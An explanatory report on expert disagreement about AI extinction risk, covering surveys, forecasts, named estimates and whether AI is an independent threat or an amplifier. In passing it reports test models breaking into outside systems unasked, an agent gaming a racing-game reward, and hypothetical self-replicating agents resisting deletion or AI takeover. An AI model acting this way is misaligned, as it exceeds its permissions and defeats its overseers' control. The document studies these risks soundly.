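# Expert Disagreement over AI Extinction Risk: Independent Threat or Amplifier of Other Catastrophes

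## The question, its terms and the two positions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Experts disagree about both the size and the nature of this risk. Some think AI could itself destroy or subjugate humanity. Others think AI is dangerous mainly because it worsens existing threats, such as war, engineered disease and the decay of institutions.

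In early 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, brought together five of its researchers to discuss whether AI is an existential risk. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet* reports their answers. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies ethics and security, and Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre for technology and security policy, thought AI was an existential risk. Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn thought it was not, and Edward Geist was unsure.

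Alstott answered yes and Kalra did not, but both worried about dangers that AI could amplify. Kalra called AI "gas on the fire" and worried about climate change, nuclear war, inequality and racial hatred, but she trusted a species that had survived for so long to survive these too. Alstott put biological weapons first. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter item on the panel, he said that the return of smallpox kept him up at night. He argued that lack of knowledge used to stop people who wanted to make biological weapons, but that they no longer need much specialised equipment and AI could supply the knowledge. In this scenario, a human intends the deaths and AI makes that person more capable of causing them.

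Boudreaux feared a slow accumulation of harms that would wear away institutions and people's control over their own lives. His idea of existential harm included a future in which everybody survives but nobody does anything meaningful, so he and Kalra disagree partly about what "existential" means. Welburn imagined a world in which the owners of capital hold all the technology and wealth and make all the decisions, but he expected humanity to survive the shock. Geist said that AI "threatens to be an amplifier for human stupidity", which sounds like Kalra's view. But one of his examples was a machine that does what people ask for instead of what they want, and many arguments for AI as an independent threat start from that problem.

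*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from Queensland University of Technology, reports that three of another five experts answered no. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how each expert understood the question.

### The terms

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A plague that spared a few thousand people on one island would not count.

*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers extinction and any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, such as lasting disempowerment. If AI systems ran the world and people lived in comfort but could never take back control, that would be an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. Boudreaux had something like this in mind.

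A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, but recovery is possible. Many writers set the threshold at 10%. A nuclear war that killed one billion of the eight billion people now alive and left the rest to rebuild would qualify.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, complained that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. It classified crises by how well a state could respond to them rather than by the number of deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", the usual shorthand for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI, and says so at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). Most estimates come without such a definition, and anyone comparing Gowers's doubts with Boudreaux's yes is comparing answers to two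 different questions.

One way a disaster might come about is *misuse*, in which a person or state deliberately uses AI to cause harm. For example, Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that hackers, very probably from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used AI from the American company Anthropic in a cyberattack on about thirty companies and government agencies.

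*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. An example would be AI agents that copy themselves onto thousands of computers around the world and replace every copy that engineers delete. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations without being asked to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated. The models had acted against their developers' wishes, but the developers could still stop them, so the incidents are a warning about loss of control but do not meet the definition used here. *Misuse* is a separate route to disaster, and *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article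 in the journal *Science*, lists it separately from loss of control.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a simple failure. Researchers trained an AI agent to play a racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to win the race. Instead, the agent learned to drive in circles and collect points without finishing.

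*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A system that outdid the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work would meet the definition, but a program that could only play chess would fall well short, even if it beat every grandmaster.

*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The shorthand developed among users of the online forum LessWrong, apparently from 2009. People often state the number without giving a date or defining the catastrophe, so "My p(doom) is 10%" may mean a 10% chance that everyone dies by 2036, or a 10% chance that humans lose their influence over the world at some point.

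A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's answer to the main question. Suppose a woman rates the risk as tiny only because she is sure people could always switch off a dangerous system. That belief is her crux, since good evidence against it would raise her estimate. If she could drop a belief without changing her estimate, it is not a crux, however strongly she defends it.

People who put AI existential risk this century high are here the *concerned*, and those who put it low are the *sceptical*.

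The first position is that AI is an *independent threat*, meaning that AI systems could end or permanently disempower humanity through their own actions, even if no human wants that result. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds a strong form of this view. The Debrief quotes him warning of "an almost guaranteed event" that could bring existential catastrophe. His reason is that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be controlled.

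People who call AI an *amplifier* think it matters mainly because it makes other dangers more likely or more severe. Staff at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) came close to this view in 2026, when they wrote that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". They also wrote that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk", where "simply" implies that it may also introduce new ones. Neither position implies a particular level of risk. Someone can think AI is an amplifier and consider the danger grave, as Alstott's example suggests, or think AI could in principle destroy humanity unaided and consider the chance tiny.

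### Why the period matters

The chance that something happens by 2126 cannot be lower than the chance that it happens by 2036, because the longer period contains the shorter, but it can be much higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of extinction from AI is a constant 0.1% a year. The chance that humanity survives *n* years is then 0.999 to the power of *n*, so the risk is about 1% over ten years, 3% over thirty and 9.5% over a century. Each figure is correct only for its own period, so the claim "the risk is about 3%" is true for thirty years but false for ten years or a century.

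The period an estimate covers matters more because hardly anyone expects the risk to be constant. One person may expect superintelligence within five years and think that humanity will either perish soon afterwards or learn to live with it, so nearly all the risk she sees this century falls in the first decade. Another may expect superintelligence in fifty years and see almost no danger before then but a great deal after. The two might give the same estimate for the century, yet seem to hold opposing views when asked about the next ten years.

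Estimates of AI extinction risk cover very different periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate for the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has spoken of three decades. Gowers mentions circles in which a 30% chance that everyone dies within five years is not an extreme position. Forecasters often choose the year 2100, as a RAND researcher noted in Scientific American when he introduced his team's study of how AI could cause extinction. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes under an act of Congress that covers the next thirty years.

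According to The Debrief, Welburn and Kalra denied that AI *currently* represents an irreversible threat. The word "currently" can limit this claim to the present, so someone could agree with it about 2024 and still fear that AI will be such a threat in 2050.

### A short history

Both worries are older than today's AI. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, predicted that machines would in time take control from people. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, raised both worries. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a machine may act faster than its makers can follow, so that they learn too late when to turn it off. He also took seriously the writer Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to rule mankind. He thought armies might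 let learning machines decide when to use nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to train on war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, it might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. Nuclear war was already a danger without such machines, but later writers would call the flaw in Wiener's machine a failure of alignment.

In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good added the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

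The subject reached a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement and its signatories: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction. A person who feared smallpox made with a chatbot's help could sign it as readily as one who feared a rogue superintelligence, which helps to explain why the coalition was so broad.

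The dispute returned to the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and two senior colleagues who stayed at the company backed much of what he wrote. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga, covering the renewed dispute for the Associated Press, sorted the doomsday scenarios into two groups: a self-improving superintelligence that comes to control people, and AI in the hands of a rogue state or other malicious users. He said no one knows how reasonable such fears are.

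### What turns on the answer

If AI systems could destroy humanity by their own conduct, the obvious response is to restrain them, and some proposals from 2026 aim to do so. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. According to Gowers, Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal, believes an international treaty to slow development would achieve far more in the short term than any theorem. On this view, stronger defences against germs and bombs are welcome but may fail against an AI that can look for gaps the defenders missed.

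If AI mainly worsens other dangers, there is a case for working on those dangers directly. Governments can stockpile vaccines, add safeguards against accidental nuclear launch and strengthen the institutions that people rely on in a crisis. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Halting AI development would not remove existing pathogens and warheads, and it would delay any benefits AI might bring.

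Money and attention are limited, so the choice matters, and it also depends on timing. In July 2025 Brookings advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, partly because artificial general intelligence seemed remote and AI agents seemed far from being able to do AI research. That premise now looks weak. Fourteen months later, as Nolan notes, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The advice might still be sound, but it would now need a different justification.

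FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) ties the kind of regulation policymakers prefer to the future they expect. Those who expect superintelligence soon, for example, may want a revolutionary approach. It also points out that access to AI is hard for any policymaker to restrict because, unlike nuclear weapons, which a small number of actors control, AI spreads quickly among states, firms and private users.

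In practice the two kinds of policy overlap, much as the reasons did at RAND. Anthropic has put stronger safeguards on its latest models to block research that could lead to biological weapons. This restricts AI to reduce a familiar danger that AI could make worse. Boudreaux, who thought AI was an existential risk, doubted that a technical fix would be enough and wanted communities that could withstand shocks. The panel went on to discuss which policies reasonable people could support while disagreeing about whether AI is an existential risk.

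## How far apart the estimates are

### What AI researchers answered

The largest body of evidence about AI researchers' views comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the results of the 2024 round. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in his essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half of them put the chance that AI leads to extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 10% or more. The median estimate must therefore be at least 10%.

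Concern may have grown less than the new figure suggests, because the survey's 2023 results varied with the wording of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers that October and gave each of them one of three questions at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, one question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. Another asked the same about the next 100 years, and a third named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two. The share who answered 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, and was highest for the version about control. Alexander does not specify which version his "over half" refers to, but if it was that one, opinion has hardly changed.

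That version bears directly on whether AI is an independent threat or an amplifier. Disasters that come from a failure to control AI are only some of the disasters AI could cause, so they cannot be more likely than the whole. Yet the narrower event got the higher median, so we cannot subtract one answer from the other to find how much of the risk researchers attribute to misuse and other causes. The higher median may be partly chance, because different people answered each version, and when most people pick round numbers, a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The survey therefore does not show how researchers divide the risk between the two positions.

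The mean answer was similar with and without a time limit of one century, at 14.4% and 16.2% respectively. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within that period, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. Both means are about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover outcomes that would amount to the end of humanity even with people still alive. It concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes when asked what they had in mind. Headlines that report the result as a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstate it.

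Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them and sorted thousands of replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not what worried them, and that their concerns were more immediate and more varied. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name misinformation, which she sees every day, as her main worry. The open question measures what is on people's minds and is a poor guide to the probability they would give extinction if asked.

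### Forecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurately forecasting world events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Participants made forecasts alone, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The institute published the results in 2023 and introduced them in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

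| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 25% | 18% |

Since extinction would also be a catastrophe, the bottom row shows roughly how often each group expects an AI catastrophe to lead to extinction, though a ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that any one person would give. The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and most of that gap is already there for catastrophe, where the experts' figure is between five and six times as high. Once a catastrophe is under way, the groups hardly differ, with experts expecting extinction in about a quarter of cases and superforecasters in a little under a fifth. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people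 at all.

The groups were still far apart after months of argument, so the institute set up an adversarial collaboration in 2023 to find out why.

Newer panels have mostly asked about other things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business went on as usual. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the tournament did, so its results sound far more alarming. It counted a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion in which nobody died, while the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

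The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts about the pace of AI progress from a wave of questions that opened in April 2026. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In that wave, at least, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, so people who forecast a low risk of extinction do not necessarily expect AI to improve slowly.

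### Estimates by named people

Individual estimates spread much more widely than the medians of groups. They also differ in what they are estimates of.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | by 2025 | 99.9% | "doom" | none given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
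| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies | none given |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | within ten years of powerful AI |
| Scott Alexander | March 2023 | about 33% | AI destroys humanity | none given |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | none given |
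| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | extinction | within thirty years |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | by 2025 | under 0.01% | "doom" | none given |

The figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which took them from other lists and warns that definitions of "doom" vary. Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's 0.01% are too far apart for definitions to explain, and the two would probably disagree just as sharply under any definition. For people in the middle of the table, differing definitions can account for most of the gap between estimates.

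Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is the clearest case. In 2023 he published a breakdown of his 46% estimate. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, whether immediate or later. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI. The remaining 15% was for ruining the future in another way, such as creating a permanent dystopia. He put the chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. A reporter could therefore accurately quote him at either 20% or 46%. He also thought AI was about equally likely to kill most people as an independent threat or as an amplifier, a distinction that hardly any other estimate makes.

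Amodei's range of 10–25% has a similar problem. He gave it in a podcast interview, where he said it covered failures of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, and conflict that AI might provoke. Someone who thinks AI only amplifies other catastrophes could therefore accept the same range.

The warnings of September 2026 were more closely about extinction itself. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the next ten years as the period for Hubinger's estimate, which puts it much further from the typical researcher's than it appears. If the risk were constant from year to year, a 5% chance over a century would be about 0.5% over the first decade, so Hubinger's estimate is at least twenty times as high. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the dispute, gave no number. His post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces,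 claimed that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim is about what his colleagues think possible, and someone who put the chance at 2% might agree with it.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in Time magazine, Irving (2026) puts the risk from developing AI smarter than humans at "about a 50% chance we all die." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a news report for Williams's estimate, which is 70% if nobody regulates or slows AI. His overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and how much risk he thinks would remain. If he thought a slowdown was as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40% (half of 70% plus half of 10%), which is below Irving's.

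Some recent warnings concern yet another event, a loss of control that people might survive for a long time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The article's headline, however, refers to extinction.

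When an estimate was made also matters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that AI made great leaps in autonomy, hacking and AI research within a single year. Figures from 2023 still circulate beside new ones, though the people who gave them may have changed their minds. Hinton's estimate has varied even without new definitions, and Alexander quotes him at "between 10% and 50%".

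### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hinton says that his figures are guesses. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the danger small, dismisses such probabilities as "moods with decimal points".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the objection in a 2024 essay arguing that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of a species building superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecasters had a good record on similar questions. But a record on ordinary questions reveals little about skill with very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives 3% to each of a hundred independent events, another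 gives 0.38%, and none of the events happens, the second looks better, even though there would be about a 5% chance of that result if the first were right. Extinction forecasts can't be scored even in this way, because extinction is a single event that would leave nobody to score them.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates also depend on how people are prompted. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who reported on the tournament, respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents had such small probabilities in mind when they wrote 5%. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that rounding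 is unlikely to explain the many answers of 10% or more. It adds that the effect has been found only once. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the researchers meant their 5%, but they don't show that the estimate is accurate. AI Impacts describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers are not expert forecasters.

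AI Impacts defends asking for the guesses anyway, because a government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on the size of its benefits and harms, whether or not it writes down a probability. A rough number from many informed people may be better than an unspoken one from whoever is in charge. The survey also refuted a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, a finding that hardly depends on the exact medians.

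Describing the risk in words instead of numbers is no safer. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could cover at least as wide a range. Two officials could both accept the phrase without discovering that one meant 1% and the other 40%.

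In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra takes the objection more seriously than most people who share her level of concern. She compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are true. Strict rules of evidence let people with different starting assumptions eventually agree, but the process is slow. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by her reckoning anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to emerge. If AI is dangerous and advancing quickly, evidence of that standard could come too late.

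Even the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so a case for spending money on safety does not depend on whether 0.38% or 3% is right. The difference might well matter to a decision to halt AI development altogether, but these forecasts are too weak to settle that decision.

### Who answers, and who gives warnings

Estimates also depend on who is asked and who replies. The 2023 survey went to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only about 7% of the people invited, and the 85% who didn't reply could in theory think the risk negligible.

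AI Impacts has some good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the extinction question. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI. Those who replied may still differ from those who did not, but activists filling in the survey did not produce the headline result.

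*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard a version of the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

Named experts are an even less random sample. People who consider AI harmless have little reason to join an alignment team, and those certain of disaster may refuse to work for an AI company. Hubinger is drawn from the people who remain. Journalists then narrow the sample further. Zeteo gathered nine experts who warned that AI could kill everyone, a criterion that excluded LeCun.

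A harsher explanation is that the warnings are marketing. Alexander describes three versions of this charge. In one, companies hint that if their product could destroy humanity, it must be powerful enough to use in any office. In another, talk of extinction distracts from plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments let only a few large, well-connected firms build AI.

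He replies that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried, and points to the 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. The 2023 results support him, since industry and university researchers both had medians of at least 5%. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

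Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei was worried about superintelligence years before he had a product to sell, so he can hardly have invented the fear for marketing. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

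This is strong evidence that the leading figures are sincere, but weaker evidence about how companies use their fears, because a firm can believe a warning and still welcome the publicity or the rules that follow. Coxon claims that executives instead soften their language in the press to sound sensible. People on both sides have commercial interests. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

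## What separates an independent threat from an amplifier

Separating the two positions in an estimate is hard because the contrast between an independent threat and an amplifier bundles three questions:

- Who intends the harm: a person, an AI system or nobody?
- What does the killing: a hazard people already know, such as a virus or a nuclear weapon, or something new?
- Would the danger exist if nobody had built AI?

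People who see AI as an independent threat answer "an AI system" to the first question and "no" to the third. Their answer to the second can vary, because an AI system working against people could use smallpox or something it invented. People who see AI as an amplifier answer "a person" or "nobody" to the first, "a known hazard" to the second, and "yes, but it would be smaller" to the third.

In the minimal sense used here, an AI system intends a harm if it selects actions that lead to it and would look for another route if people blocked the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that such behaviour requires neither consciousness nor hostility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's point that people building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating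 ants. Whether AI systems will come to have goals that conflict with ours in this way is a separate dispute.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents makes analysts tend to look only at the last person or machine in a chain of causes. It adds a third category, *structural* risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances and pushes even careful people towards dangerous choices. Its example is the European railways of 1914, which worked properly and were not misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still debate how much the timetables mattered.

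In this report, "amplifier" refers to AI that makes other catastrophes worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "risk amplifiers" differently, to mean conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, such as a race between developers.

### AI as a risk factor

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term *existential risk factors* for things that are dangerous mainly because they make other dangers worse. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines one as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that decreases it an existential security factor. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

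Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI systems that already existed or were close to release. They wanted to show that AI could raise existential risk long before it matched human intelligence. Software that recommends false claims about vaccines, for example, could weaken the response to a pandemic, and rivalry over AI between two nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely. They foresaw no significant effect on the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, except that distracted or divided governments would cope worse with any emergency. They also thought that AI could do much to reduce existential risks, which would make it a security factor too.

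One danger they discuss is AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. If states or companies race to build AI, developers may skimp on safety and still be doing so when someone builds a system nobody can control. Today's AI could therefore amplify the independent threat from later AI.

### The two positions in one formula

Suppose that a hazard, numbered *i*, has a probability *hᵢ* of causing an existential catastrophe within some period if AI plays no part. AI multiplies that probability by *mᵢ*. Let *a* be the probability that AI systems cause such a catastrophe by their own conduct. Humanity comes through the period only if it escapes all of these dangers. If they are independent of one another, its chance of doing so is the product of the separate chances of escape, and the total risk is whatever is left:

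total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*) × ∏ (1 − *mᵢhᵢ*)

The symbol ∏ means the brackets for all the hazards are multiplied together. The amplifier position is a claim about *m*, and the independent-threat position is a claim about *a*.

The figures in this table are invented. They cover thirty years and only two hazards.

| Assumption | Nuclear war | Engineered plague | AI's own conduct | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
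| No AI | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0 | 0.4% |
| AI triples both hazards | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0 | 1.2% |
| AI triples both and is itself a threat | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5% | 6.1% |
| AI multiplies both by 25.5 | 2.55% | 7.65% | 0 | 10% |

The third total, for example, is 1 − 0.95 × 0.997 × 0.991, or about 0.061.

Tripling both hazards adds only 0.8 percentage points to the total, because both were small. A 5% risk from AI's own conduct then adds almost five points. With these baselines, amplification alone brings the total to 10% only if AI multiplies the hazards about 25 times. Someone who makes the alarming forecast that AI will make war and plague three times as dangerous can consistently put the total near 1%. Anyone who puts it at 10% must assume a sizeable *a*, a very large *m* or much higher baselines. If both baselines were ten times as high, a multiplier of about 2.5 would be enough.

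The dispute therefore depends on the size of *a* and on whether *m* can be very large. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives one reason to think *m* can be. It describes three layers of defence: preventing a disaster, responding before it spreads across the world, and being resilient enough for some people to survive it. Extinction is most likely when all three are weak, and a risk factor may weaken them without killing anyone itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that prevention fails 20% of the time, response then fails 10%, and resilience then fails 5%. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If AI triples the chance of failure at every layer, the risk becomes 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. A multiplier of 25 therefore doesn't require any single enormous effect, but it does require AI to seriously damage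 all the defences and repair none of them.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out the case that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and put them in more people's hands. In one version of the argument, large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, such as genocide, but AI could do the work instead. AI Impacts notes that the argument doesn't show how strong this effect is, and that AI which speeds up research in general should also speed up research into protection. AI may well reduce some risks while raising others. If AI tripled the risk of nuclear war in the example but halved the risk from plague, the total would be about 0.45%, hardly more than without AI.

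Sienicki and Sienicki insist that nobody can demonstrate amplification without stating the baseline it is measured against, and the choice of period can change the answer. Suppose human scientists would have invented a weapon in fifty years, but AI helps them invent it in ten. AI then creates nearly all the risk from that weapon over the next thirty years, but may add little over a century. If people would never have invented the weapon without AI, *h* is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. The formula would then need another term for people's use of weapons that only AI made possible. A person would intend the harm, as in the amplifier view, but the danger would not exist without AI.

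The formula's assumption that the dangers are independent is also false. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition can weaken safeguards against every kind of AI disaster, and that misuse may involve systems that act on their own. This matters less when the probabilities are small. With the figures in the third row, the total must lie between 5%, the largest of the three risks, and 6.2%, their sum. Estimating the separate risks is a bigger problem, because a war could leave a country unable to contain a plague it would have stopped in peacetime. An estimate of the risk from plague has to include that possibility.

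### Hard cases

The three questions are easy to answer for a rogue superintelligence with a weapon of its own design. These five cases are harder.

| Case | Who intends the harm? | What does the killing? | Would the danger exist without AI? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a virus with AI's guidance | A person | A known hazard | Yes, but smaller | Amplifier |
| An AI agent starts a war between states | The AI agent, or nobody if it made a mistake | A known hazard | War would, but this cause of war would not | Independent threat, or amplifier if it was a mistake |
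| A race for AI ends in nuclear war | Nobody | A known hazard | Nuclear war would, but this quarrel would not | Amplifier |
| An AI system takes control using only known weapons | The AI system | A known hazard | The weapons would, but the attacker would not | Independent threat |
| Institutions that depend on AI slowly decay | Nobody | A known hazard, or nothing if people survive without power | In part | Depends on how it ends |

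In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats the terrorist's case as a direct path from human intent to mass death, in which AI makes existing steps easier. He compares it to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected seventeen others. Investigators concluded that the attacker knew how to grow and dry very pure spores and had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. AI would matter most to someone who lacked that knowledge, so its effect depends on what such a person could have done without it, using a library and a search engine.

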